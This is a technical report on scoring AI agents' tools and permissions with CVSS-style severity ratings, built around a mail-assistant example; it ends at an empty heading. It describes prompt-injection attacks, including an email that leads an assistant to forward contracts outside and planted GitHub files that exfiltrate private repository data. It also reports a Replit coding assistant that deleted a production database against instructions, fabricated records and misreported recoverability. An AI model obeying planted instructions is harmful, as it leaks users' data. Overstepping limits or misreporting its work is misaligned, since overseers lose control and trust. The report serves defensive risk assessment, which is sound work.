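# Scoring AI agent tools and permissions with CVSS-style severity ratings

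## What CVSS measures, and what an agent's tools and permissions are

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a public method for rating the severity of a flaw in software, hardware or firmware from 0 to 10. Security teams use the scores to compare flaws and decide which to repair first. Since 2025, several groups have adapted the method to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. CVSS is hard to apply to agents because the danger often comes from what an agent's owner has permitted it to do, and an agent can do a great deal of damage even when all the software around it works as designed.

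### Who keeps CVSS, and how a score comes about

According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, hardware and software vendors first developed CVSS because the security community needed a uniform way to rate severity. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, now owns the standard and licenses it to anyone for free. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, when SecurityWeek reported that it had more than 650 member organisations from over 100 countries. The US National Vulnerability Database, a government catalogue of publicly known flaws, still supports version 3.1 alongside 4.0, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*.

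Both versions sort scores into the same bands: 0.0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical.

An analyst does not pick the number directly. The analyst answers a fixed set of questions, called metrics, and a calculator turns the answers into a score. The metrics come in groups, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) rearranged somewhat:

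| Group | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Who fills it in (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Lasting features of the flaw: how an attacker reaches it and what harm follows | The same, with harm to other systems rated separately | The vendor, or a third party such as NVD |
| Temporal, renamed Threat | State of exploit code, availability of a fix, confidence in the report | State of exploit code and known attacks only | The organisation that runs the software |
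| Environmental | Importance of the affected system, local defences | The same, with an added value for injury to people | The organisation that runs the software |
| Supplemental | Does not exist | Extra facts, such as whether attackers can automate the attack; no effect on the score | The vendor, if it wishes |

The base group contributes most of a CVSS score and has two sets of metrics. The exploitability metrics rate whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or needs physical access to the machine (attack vector), which defences the attacker must get past (attack complexity), what kind of account the attacker needs (privileges required), and whether a victim must take some action (user interaction). Version 4.0 adds a metric for attacks that depend on conditions on the target, such as a race the attacker must win. The impact metrics rate whether the attacker can read information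 (confidentiality), alter it (integrity), or put the system out of service (availability).

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a stranger on the internet sends a crafted request to a web server, and the server returns the administrator's password in plain text. The attacker needs no account, no trick and no help from a victim. The analyst enters High for the loss of confidentiality and None for integrity and availability, which gives a score of 7.5. The attacker might do far worse with the password, but FIRST tells analysts to score only the outcome that the known facts support, and nothing in the case shows that the attacker can reach a login prompt. In the second case, a user who already has a low-privilege account on the machine extracts the same password. That attacker can log out and log back in as administrator,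 so all three losses are High and the score is 7.8. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the underlying answers, in a compressed line of text called a vector string, so that others can check this kind of reasoning.

CVSS 4.0 scores rest on expert opinion. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the organization sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups for severity. It ranked the groups with the algorithm used to rank chess players, then fitted the ranking to the scale and to the old severity bands. A score is therefore closer to a rank than to a measure of harm. Experts regard a flaw scored 8.0 as worse than one scored 4.0, but the method doesn't show that it is twice as bad.

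### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences are if someone exploits a flaw. Risk also includes how likely exploitation is in a particular setting. NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk," and FIRST has stressed the difference since version 3.1, after concerns that people were using the base score in place of a full risk assessment. In the guide to version 4.0, FIRST repeats that the base score leaves out all threat and environmental factors and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

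FIRST says that a score that combines the base, threat and environmental metrics, which it labels CVSS-BTE, is "much closer to 'Risk'". Even that score omits the financial cost of a breach, the number of customers affected, legal duties and damage to reputation, all of which FIRST places outside CVSS.

The CVSS score in circulation is usually the base score. NVD supplies only base metrics, and when a vendor withholds details, NVD assumes the worst, so a flaw it knows nothing about gets a 10.0. The base score also assumes that the attacker knows the target well and that the target is in whatever configuration the attack requires. These assumptions are reasonable for a warning but make the score a poor forecast. A flaw reachable over the network keeps its base score even on a machine with no route to the internet, and only the organisation that runs the machine can correct for that, by filling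 in the environmental metrics.

### Agents, tools and permissions

In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. There is no generally accepted definition, as OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, acknowledges in version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS raises a CVSS score according to ten traits of the agent. OWASP's working definition is narrower than ours and requires the system to define and pursue goals autonomously, plan, and act through external tools with the help of memory and context. We use the broader definition because an assistant that never sets its own goals can still delete its owner's files.

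A tool is a function the agent can call to read from or act on an outside system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. In MCP, a program called a server provides the tools, and a client inside the user's application connects to it. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, the inputs it expects, and usually a plain-language description. The model chooses a tool and supplies the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server carries it out. The client then passes the result to the model, which may call another tool based on that result.

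Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it leaves the form of any approval step to whoever builds the application.

A permission defines which data and systems a tool call may read, change or delete. The same tool can have very different permissions depending on its credentials. A file tool, for example, might reach one folder or a company's whole drive. MCP makes the server responsible for access control, and a server may limit the tools a caller sees to those the caller is authorised to use.

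A permission, if the server enforces it, limits what a tool call can do, while the labels that MCP lets a server attach to its tools only describe what a call is supposed to do. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside a closed set of systems. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses that these labels are hints. A dishonest server can mark a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. If a server omits the labels, the client is supposed to assume the worst on all four, though clients vary in how strictly they do so.

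### A mail assistant

One example will serve throughout. An office worker has an assistant that sorts mail, answers routine questions and keeps a shared drive tidy. It reads messages from anyone who writes to the worker's address, strangers included, and it has four tools:

| Tool | What a call does | How far the permission goes |
|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Returns the text of messages | The whole mailbox |
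| search_drive | Finds files and returns their contents | Read only |
| send_mail | Sends a message from the worker's address | Any recipient |
| delete_file | Removes a file from the drive | No recovery afterwards |

Each tool has an obvious use, and none contains a programming error. The read-only limit on search_drive protects less than it seems to, because delete_file acts on the same drive.

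Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack works because the user's request and the body of an email both reach the model as text. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar entry.

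Suppose a stranger sends the office worker a message that looks like a supplier's query but, further down, asks for the current contracts to be found and forwarded to an outside address "for verification". The worker asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The assistant calls read_mail, which puts the stranger's text into the model's input. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it calls search_drive to get the contracts and send_mail to send them to the outside address. Every call is within the assistant's permissions, and the stranger hasn't had to break into any system.

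Researchers have demonstrated this type of attack using a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail assistant has all three. Without send_mail, the planted message could no longer make the assistant email the contracts out, but it could still make it delete them. The MCP project therefore holds that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

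An agent can do damage without an attacker. In one OWASP scenario, an agent misreads an instruction to clear a cache as an order to delete the root directory, and deletes it using commands it is permitted to run. The mail assistant could make a similar mistake with delete_file after a vague request to clean up old documents.

### Why teams want one number

In a large organisation, the person who decides whether the assistant may have these tools faces many such requests. When a department wants to connect a new tool, a score with a cut-off gives the security team a rule that it can apply consistently and defend afterwards. The payment card industry already uses CVSS this way. It built CVSS into its data security standard in 2007, and according to FIRST's version 3.1 guide, a merchant must show that none of its systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher.

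NVD lists two common uses of CVSS, which are rating the flaws an organisation finds on its own systems and ranking repair work. A team that runs fifty agents would want a similar ranking, with the agents that most need narrower permissions at the top. OWASP intends AIVSS scores to help an organisation decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

A client also has to decide how much human review each call needs. It might let a read-only tool from a trusted server run unattended but ask for confirmation before a deletion. Confirmation takes time, and the people who build and buy agents disagree about whether it is worth it. According to the Model Context Protocol project, developers of autonomous agents tend to see the prompts as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, while large companies want a richer set of labels than the protocol offers. A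 severity score seems to offer a way to decide which calls a person must review.

The demand has grown as attention has moved from what models write to what agents can access. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP raised "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in its 2026 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, which is separate from AIVSS. The term covers the tools, credentials and access rights an agent holds beyond what is prudent. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on practitioner consensus, so the rise is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often such harm occurs. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list and works for a security company, recommends read-only tools instead of general connectors, requests made under the user's own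 limited identity, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

Following that advice, the team might restrict the mail assistant's send_mail tool to colleagues, or require the worker to confirm every call to delete_file. A useful score should fall when the team makes such a change, and fall further for the change that matters more. It would also have to account for a mailbox open to strangers, a model that may or may not obey them, and four tools that are each unremarkable alone. It is unclear whether a single number can express how dangerous this assistant is.

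## Scoring a permission when there is no flaw to exploit

CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in software that connects AI agents to their tools through MCP. It allows remote code execution, so an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives its CVSS score as 9.6, in the Critical band, and reports that hundreds of thousands of developers use the affected software. An analyst who scores this flaw can examine a specific piece of code that does something its programmers never intended, and how an attacker could reach it.

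The mail assistant's send_mail tool can also send a company's contracts to a stranger, but its code contains no error to patch. FIRST describes the base metrics as "intrinsic qualities" of a vulnerability, constant over time and the same in every organisation. A permission doesn't fit that description, because the worker's employer chose it and can change it at any time, and another company may have chosen differently for the same tool.

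Some cases involve both a permission and a flaw. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding agent Cursor, CVE-2026-22708, that involves a list of commands the agent may run without approval. An attacker could tamper with the environment in which those commands ran, so that a harmless command, approved automatically because it was on the list, delivered the attacker's code. Another flaw, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, allowed the agent's own output to change the boundary of its sandbox. Both flaws have CVE numbers because a limit failed. CVSS can rate that kind of failure, but it has no way to rate a limit that works as intended and still allows too much.

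In 2025, a coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database, with no attacker involved and despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then fabricated thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion couldn't be undone. OWASP uses the case to argue that an attacker with a prompt injection would have exploited the same permissions. But an analyst can't score half of the CVSS base metrics for the deletion itself, because those metrics rate things such as an attacker's route and privileges.

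### A tool's code and a tool's authority

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scored the code of 222 Python MCP servers collected from GitHub. Automated analysers found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 servers (86%) and produced 15,962 findings in total. The most common weakness, at 30.4% of findings, was missing authorisation, where code performs an action without checking whether the caller may request it.

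Their score does not start from CVSS. It uses ratings from two catalogues, one of software weaknesses and one of attack patterns, that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. For each weakness:

Risk = (LA × LE × MI) × (TS × CC)

The first bracket stands for likelihood. It multiplies the likelihood of attack (LA), the likelihood of exploit (LE) and the number of development stages at which programmers can introduce the weakness (MI). The second bracket stands for impact and multiplies typical severity (TS) by the number of kinds of harm that can follow (CC).

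MI is an odd measure of likelihood, since the number of stages at which a mistake can enter a program is weak evidence of how often anyone exploits it. The likelihood data are also thin, because 76.4% of entries in the weakness catalogue have no rating for likelihood of exploit. Kumar and colleagues filled the gaps from the attack catalogue where they could. About two thirds of the servers with weaknesses fall in the High or Very High band, but the bands come from rescaling the scores between the lowest and highest in the sample, so they rank the servers against one another and do not show how dangerous any of them is.

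For agents, the most informative result is the score for the confused deputy, a weakness in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The mail assistant has this weakness. On a scale where the worst weakness scores 100, the confused deputy scores 5.0, while SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, scores 83.3. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the real danger of a confused deputy depends on which tools and resources the server can reach, and the catalogues don't record that. Their study also excludes the effect of prompt injection on the model.

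A tool's code and its authority can therefore vary independently. A file server gets the same score whether its credential gives access to one folder or the whole drive, because the code is identical. The analysers might find nothing in a carefully written send_mail server, as they did with 31 servers, but it could still send the contracts to anyone.

### NIST's score for features that people misuse

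Security specialists faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, which LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides vulnerabilities into software flaws, insecure configuration settings, and features that people can misuse. Unlike a flaw, a misusable feature is there because it is useful, but it is safe only as long as some assumption about trust holds. In one NIST example, an email program displays formatted messages with links, and its designers assumed that users would not receive malicious links and click on them.

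The send_mail tool fits this description well, because its safety depends on the assumption that the instructions the model follows come from the worker. The tool's permission is harder to classify. NIST counts access control lists, which set users' file privileges, as configuration settings, and it scores those with a separate system. It treats a setting as a misuse issue if the setting turns a whole feature on or off, and as a configuration issue if it changes only the feature's security. By that test, removing send_mail falls under the misuse system, and removing the confirmation step before each message falls under the configuration system.

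CMSS keeps the six base metrics and the equations of CVSS version 2, then the current version. Access vector, authentication and access complexity measure exploitability, and the other three metrics rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as None, Partial or Complete. The important change is that access complexity also covers how likely the user is to misuse the feature in the way the attacker wants. NIST defines a user as "a person or entity" whose direct actions misuse the feature. That definition is broad enough to include an AI agent, although LeMay and colleagues almost certainly weren't thinking of language models.

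If the stranger's email gets some of the contracts out, the loss of confidentiality is Partial. The CVSS 2 equations then give three different scores, depending on whom the analyst counts as the user:

| Who counts as the user | Access complexity | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which seldom follows planted instructions | High | 2.6 |
| The agent, which often follows them | Medium | 4.3 |
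| The worker, who need do nothing unusual | Low | 5.0 |

CMSS can record whether the model tends to obey, but only in coarse steps that don't distinguish "often" from "almost always".

CMSS's treatment of impact suits agents less well because it counts only direct effects. When a user clicks a link to a fake bank website, LeMay and colleagues rate the loss of confidentiality as None, because typing a password into the site is a later step. They rate the loss of integrity as Partial, because the link does not lead where it claims to, and the resulting score is 4.3. An analyst who scored the mail assistant's tools one at a time under this rule would record little impact for read_mail, even though the attack starts there.

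CMSS base scores also assume that privileges follow accepted good practice. An overly broad permission affects the score only when an organisation fills in the environmental metrics, which can change it considerably. The imitation bank link and a malicious file that seems to come from a friend both have a base score of 4.3. LeMay and colleagues then score them for two invented organisations with different defences and different potential losses, and the final scores are 5.5 for the link and 2.8 for the file.

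CMSS has a metric that rates defences by how much they reduce misuse, in bands of 1 to 25%, 26 to 75% and 76 to 100%. A team could estimate this for an agent by planting the same instructions with and without a filter and counting how often they succeed. The top band is too wide, because a filter that misses almost a quarter of attacks gets the same rating as one that stops them all.

NIST said in 2012 that CMSS was not ready for organisations to adopt. There was no dictionary of misuse vulnerabilities to score, and no standard way to record how one vulnerability depends on another. The first gap would matter with agents because developers add new tools all the time, and the second because the theft of the contracts depends on three tools at once.

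### How other fields adapted CVSS

Robotics researchers wrote a new formula, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which Muth and Margraf (2026) describe in *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* as an extension of CVSS that covers safety, physical impact and cascading effects. Muth and Margraf report that it has been tested in practice but remains heavily centred on robots. For water plants and similar infrastructure, they propose their own index, which adjusts the finished CVSS score. The index raises any score below 5.0 to 5.0, multiplies the result by up to 2.25 for a controller that is close to the physical process and visible from the internet, and adds a bonus for evidence of attacks. They set these values high on purpose because they consider a missed danger far worse than a false alarm in critical infrastructure.

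MITRE's rubric for medical devices keeps the CVSS formula unchanged. An analyst answers questions about the device and its clinical use, and the answers determine a value for each standard CVSS metric. A hospital can then compare the result with any other CVSS score because both come from the same formula.

This kind of guidance would help with agents when analysts disagree about how to score an existing metric, but not when the formula has no term for something that matters. Prompt injection involves both problems.

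### The exploitability formula and a hidden instruction

In CVSS 3.1, as Inventive HQ's *CVSS v3.1 Calculator* sets out, the exploitability part of the score is a product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The abbreviations stand for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction. Each answer has a fixed number attached, and higher numbers mean an easier attack. For the stranger's email with the hidden request for contracts, an analyst might answer as follows:

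| Metric | Answer | Reason | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The stranger can send mail from anywhere | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | The message needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | The stranger needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None or Required | Open to dispute | 0.85 or 0.62 |

Exploitability is 3.89 if the attack needs no user interaction and 2.84 if it does. If the only harm is a High loss of confidentiality, the impact part is 3.60, and the calculator adds the two parts and rounds up. *CVSS v3.1 Risk Calculator* displays the case with user interaction, which has a base score of 6.5. Without user interaction, the score is 7.5. Whether the attack requires user interaction is debatable, and the answer determines whether it is rated Medium or High.

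There is a case for scoring the attack either as needing user interaction or as needing none. It does nothing until the worker asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, but the worker would have made that request anyway and may never see the stranger's message. If the assistant runs on a schedule, nobody makes a request at all. In CMSS, NIST rates an attack on an email program that displays messages automatically as needing no user action, because the user will presumably open the program at some point. That reasoning supports None, which seems the better answer for an assistant whose whole purpose is to read mail. CVSS 4.0 has a middle value, Passive, for ordinary and unwitting involvement, which would suit the worker's request.

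The choice also determines whether adding a safeguard changes the score. Suppose the team makes the worker approve every outgoing message. An analyst who had entered None would now enter Required, and the score would fall from 7.5 to 6.5. An analyst who had already entered Required because of the morning request would keep that entry, and the score would stay at 6.5.

Guidance could settle that dispute, but the score would still leave out how often the attack succeeds. Two assistants might have the same tools but run on different models, one that follows the hidden request once in a hundred tries and one that follows it almost every time. Both can get an exploitability of 3.89 and a score of 7.5, because the stranger reaches both over the network, without an account and with the same involvement from the worker. An analyst could rate attack complexity High for the first assistant, arguing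 that success depends on something outside the attacker's control, and its score would drop to 5.9. But attack complexity has only two values, so an attack that works once in a hundred tries would get the same complexity rating as any other attack the analyst considered unreliable.

A critique on the website dotat.at objects to the addition and compares it to "adding miles to minutes". Risk analysts usually multiply an event's likelihood by its impact. If CVSS multiplied impact by a measured success rate, the first assistant's result would be about a hundredth of the second's. Because CVSS adds instead, the 3.60 points for impact remain no matter how rarely the attack works.

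A low success rate protects the worker only if something else limits the number of attempts, because a stranger can easily send many emails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred messages give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give a 95% chance. A team choosing between the two models would still want to know how their success rates differ, and a CVSS base score may not show this.

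### What tests of CVSS on language models found

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) examined how well CVSS and three other rating systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They chose eight attacks from each of seven types, 56 in all, including prompt injections, jailbreaks (which get a model to ignore its restrictions), private data extraction and training data poisoning. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rate every attack, then combined the ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them. For CVSS, they used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same answer.

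Many of the answers hardly varied. The attack vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. Privileges required and user interaction were None for most, and the extraction attacks affected only confidentiality. Only attack complexity varied relatively widely. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that existing metrics are inadequate for attacks on language models.

The data support a narrower claim. Attackers reach online models over a network, so the same attack vector for every flaw may be correct, and a collection of web server flaws would look much the same. The final scores also vary more than the separate answers suggest. The eight prompt injections range from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical), and much of that spread comes from disputable answers. User interaction is Required for four and None for four, while attack complexity is High for five and Low for three.

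Three of the eight scores for jailbreaks that work without access to the model's internals are also miscalculated. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, the answers printed beside them give 5.8 for two attacks listed at 7.2, and 3.7 for one listed at 5.4.

The larger worry is that language models assign the ratings. Llama at first marked user interaction as Required for the jailbreaks because the attacker interacts with the system, and a human reviewer had to explain that the metric covers only people other than the attacker. To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the combined ratings with existing ones for nine known software flaws, and the CVSS answers matched completely for seven. All nine flaws date from 2019 or earlier, so the official ratings may have been in the models' training data. Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed that the models tended to rely on memorised values.

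Later work gives more reason for caution about severity scores from language models. In *From Description to Score* (2025), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues had five families of models score more than 31,000 catalogued flaws and found that performance depended on both the model and the metric. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how eight models, including GPT-4o, misjudge severity in bug bounty reports, which outside researchers submit to companies that pay them for finding flaws. Averaging the scores of three models removes some of the noise but not an error that all three share.

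*SkillVetBench* (2026), a test closer to agents, gave much lower scores. It applies CVSS 4.0 to skills, which are packages that give an agent a new ability. The mean score was 3.57 for skills that contained prompt injections and 1.84 for those that exposed data, both in the Low band. The paper attributes the low score for data exposure to static scoring's inability to model leaks that arise from a skill's written instructions. The evidence for this is limited because the paper compares the CVSS scores with risk dimensions it introduces itself and with the verdicts of a language model acting as judge.

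The two sets of results use different versions of CVSS and rate different things, so neither refutes the other. But a cut-off of 4.0, like the payment card industry's, would reject all eight of Mansour Bahar and Wazan's prompt injections and pass a skill with the average score in *SkillVetBench*.

### Ways to do without the standard exploitability metrics

One option is to assume that misuse will happen and score only its impact. The rating for send_mail would then depend on what a call can do and whom it can reach, regardless of whether the cause is a planted instruction or the model's own mistake. This approach would also cover the Replit deletion, and a tool's rating would stay the same when the owner replaced the model. The drawback is that some sensible precautions would not improve the score. A team that blocked incoming mail from strangers would have the same score as before, because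 the tool could still do as much damage.

A team can also score the route by which hostile text reaches the tool. Privileges required would then mean the account an attacker needs to place text where the agent will read it. Anyone can write to the worker's address, so the value for the mail assistant is None. If the team limited the assistant to mail from colleagues, the value would become Low, and a confidentiality-only score of 7.5 would fall to 6.5.

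*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) works out such routes for a system that gives clinical recommendations. It breaks each attack into a tree of steps and calculates the exploitability of a path from CVSS data. On the prompt injection branch, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, in one of five ways, and then inject an instruction directly or indirectly. Each step takes its rating from a representative catalogued flaw. This is reasonable for a step such as breaking into a message channel, where the difficulty lies in the software. It is much weaker for the step where the model follows the injected instruction, because a flaw catalogued in another product provides little evidence about how this model will respond.

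The remaining option is to replace the exploitability metrics with traits of the agent, such as how far it can act without approval. OWASP's AIVSS does this only partly, because it keeps the CVSS score as its base. These traits address what an agent might do after it receives hostile text, which CVSS's "attack vector" and "privileges required" metrics do not. But they describe how the agent is built, and two agents built the same way can run on models that follow planted instructions at very different rates.

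## Rating a tool's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability

Whatever a team decides about exploitability, it still has to rate the harm a tool call can do. CVSS 3.1 asks for three answers, one each for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). FIRST gives each answer a weight: 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the weights into an impact sub-score (ISS):

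ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the harm stays within the compromised system, the calculator multiplies ISS by 6.42 to get the impact part of the score. It uses a different formula if the harm reaches other systems. The easiest attack route adds 3.89 for exploitability, as it did for the stranger's email.

The formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of three independent events occurs, so each additional High impact adds less to the score. The first adds 3.60 points, the second 1.58 and the third 0.70.

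The weights come from a FIRST committee's judgment rather than from measurement. The committee sorted real flaws into severity groups, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups. The committee accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination it regarded as High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A difference of a few tenths between two tools therefore means little.

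### Ratings for the mail assistant

FIRST defines a loss of confidentiality as disclosure to someone who isn't authorised. When read_mail returns a message to the worker's own assistant, no such disclosure has happened yet. To rate a tool on its own, an analyst therefore has to assume that an attacker controls every call to it and sees whatever it returns.

The table makes that assumption, and also assumes the easiest attack route and all harm confined to one system. For comparison, it includes a fifth tool that the mail assistant doesn't have, run_command, which runs any command on a company server.

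| Tool | C | I | A | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | High | None | None | 7.5 | Exposes the whole mailbox and changes nothing |
| search_drive | High | None | None | 7.5 | Exposes every file, but cannot alter any |
| send_mail | None | Low | None | 5.3 | Returns no data; adds false messages but cannot edit existing ones |
| delete_file | None | High | None | 7.5 | Can destroy any file, though the drive keeps running |
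| run_command | High | High | High | 9.8 | Can read, alter or shut down anything on the server |

The integrity rating for send_mail is the most debatable. FIRST defines Low integrity impact as changes that are limited in amount and do no direct, serious harm to the affected component. A few false messages in the sent folder fit that definition. A forged payment request could cost a client a lot of money, but only if the client acts on it, and analysts are supposed to count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve. If the company's own systems treat a message from the worker's address as an approval, High is the better rating and raises the score to 7.5.

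CVSS 4.0 adds another reason to record some loss of integrity for send_mail. FIRST now counts integrity as harmed when users can deny having taken critical actions, for instance because the logs are inadequate. If the mail system puts the worker's name on everything the assistant sends, nobody can easily tell later which of them wrote a given message.

Deleting a file affects integrity under CVSS, even though many people would call the file unavailable, because FIRST uses integrity for a service's data and availability for its operation. In an example from FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), an attacker can modify or delete all the web files in a directory, and the only impact is on integrity because the web server still runs. The definition in version 3.1 makes the same distinction. So delete_file normally scores 7.5. Rating availability High as well would raise the score to 9.1, in the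 Critical band, which is correct only if the drive holds files whose deletion would stop a service.

The ratings also depend on who the attacker is, because CVSS counts only what an attacker gains. A colleague who can already read the shared drive gains nothing from search_drive, so all three impacts are None and the score is 0.0. The same colleague would gain access to the whole mailbox through read_mail.

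The CVSS version also affects the score. In version 3.1, FIRST's two password thefts score 7.5 for the stranger and 7.8 for the local user. In the version 4.0 guide, the order reverses, with 8.8 for the stranger and 8.5 for the local user. (The vector string printed for the stranger marks availability as High instead of confidentiality, which looks like a mistake.) The stranger's metric values match those for read_mail in the table, so a team that moved to version 4.0 would see that tool's score rise by 1.3 points without any change to the tool.

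### One secret or a million records

A loss of confidentiality is High if the attacker obtains everything in the affected component, or obtains only some restricted information whose disclosure does direct, serious harm. FIRST gives an administrator's password as an example of the second case. The second condition is sensible because one password can be more useful to an attacker than a thousand routine messages. But it means a tool that can read one password and a tool that can read a million customer records may both score 7.5.

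As a result, narrowing a permission doesn't always lower the score. Suppose the team restricts read_mail to messages from the past week. The attacker can now reach perhaps a hundredth of the mailbox, but if that week's mail includes a confidential contract or a working password, the confidentiality rating is still High. To lower the rating to Low and the score to 5.3, the team has to keep all such material out of the tool's reach, for example by restricting the tool to a folder of newsletters.

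### Where the scale stops

High is the maximum value for each of the three metrics. If read_mail has already made an agent's confidentiality rating High, adding search_drive doesn't change the score, even though the attacker can now read the drive too. Once all three metrics are High, the impact part of the score is 5.87 and no further tool can raise it. An agent that can run commands on one server scores 9.8, and it still scores 9.8 if its owner also gives it access to the payroll database, the cloud account and every mailbox in the company.

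The agents with the broadest permissions will tie at the top, which is a serious problem for a security team ranking fifty agents because those are the ones it most needs to tell apart. Version 4.0 has a similar limit. For harm within the compromised system, its most severe group requires only High ratings for confidentiality and integrity, and availability then adjusts the score slightly within that group. OWASP's AIVSS tries to recover some of the lost detail by treating an agent's tools as a separate factor.

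### Tools that do harm only together

A more realistic attacker for the mail assistant is a stranger who can exchange mail with it but can't see what its tools return. The analyst then has to work out what each set of tools would let that stranger do. The following scores assume that the model follows planted instructions and that data can leave only through send_mail.

| Tools in the set | What the stranger can achieve | C | I | A | Score |
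|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Nothing; the text stays with the assistant | None | None | None | 0.0 |
| read_mail, send_mail | Obtain the mail and send false messages | High | Low | None | 8.2 |
| read_mail, send_mail, search_drive | The same, and obtain the files | High | Low | None | 8.2 |
| read_mail, search_drive, delete_file | Destroy files but obtain nothing | None | High | None | 7.5 |
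| All four | Obtain mail and files, then destroy the files | High | High | None | 9.1 |

The send_mail tool alone can't leak the mailbox because the assistant has nothing from the mailbox to send, while read_mail alone can fetch the messages but can't send them to anyone outside. Together they score 8.2, higher than either tool in the first table. A security team that approved each tool separately would not have rated the combination.

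FIRST lets an analyst give a single score to a chain of flaws that an attacker exploits one after another. The score uses the easiest exploitability answers and the worst impact answers found in the chain. In FIRST's example, one flaw has Low impacts and lets a remote attacker run code on a machine. The attacker then uses a second flaw, which only a local user can exploit and whose impacts are all High. The chain counts as a remote attack with three High impacts.

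Applying this rule to the ratings for single tools gives the full mail assistant 9.1, the same as the table. If the team removed send_mail, the rule would still give 9.1, because read_mail would still contribute its High for confidentiality, whereas tracing what the stranger can do gives 7.5. FIRST's rule assumes that the analyst has already established that one step leads to the next, which is the hard part of scoring a list of tools.

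Taking the worst rating can also score a set of tools too low. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 types of threat to systems that use MCP, all demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. One is chaining individually harmless tools into a route for stealing data. Another, called privacy inversion, is deriving private facts from individually harmless sources. For example, an assistant might infer a worker's illness from a taxi receipt, a calendar gap and a pharmacy newsletter. Each source might rate Low for confidentiality, so the rule would rate all three together Low, even though together they reveal the illness.

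Shen and colleagues also describe an attack from early 2025 in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one of the files, the planted text led it to call a second tool and send out data from the developer's private repositories. Sandboxing didn't help because the assistant had legitimate access to both the public and private repositories.

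Rating every set of tools would be impractical, because four tools make 15 sets and twenty make more than a million. An extra tool can't take options away from an attacker, so the full set is always the worst case. A team can rate the full set, then rate it again with each tool removed in turn, which takes 21 ratings for twenty tools.

For the mail assistant, removing send_mail lowers the score from 9.1 to 7.5. Removing delete_file lowers it to 8.2. Removing read_mail lowers it to 8.1, because an attacker would then need an account on the shared drive to plant a file with instructions in it. The difference between 8.1 and 8.2 is too small to matter, but by this measure the team should restrict send_mail first. Removing search_drive would keep the contracts on the drive from leaving the company, but the score would stay at 9.1 because access to the mailbox alone is enough to make confidentiality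 High.

### What the three metrics leave to other fields

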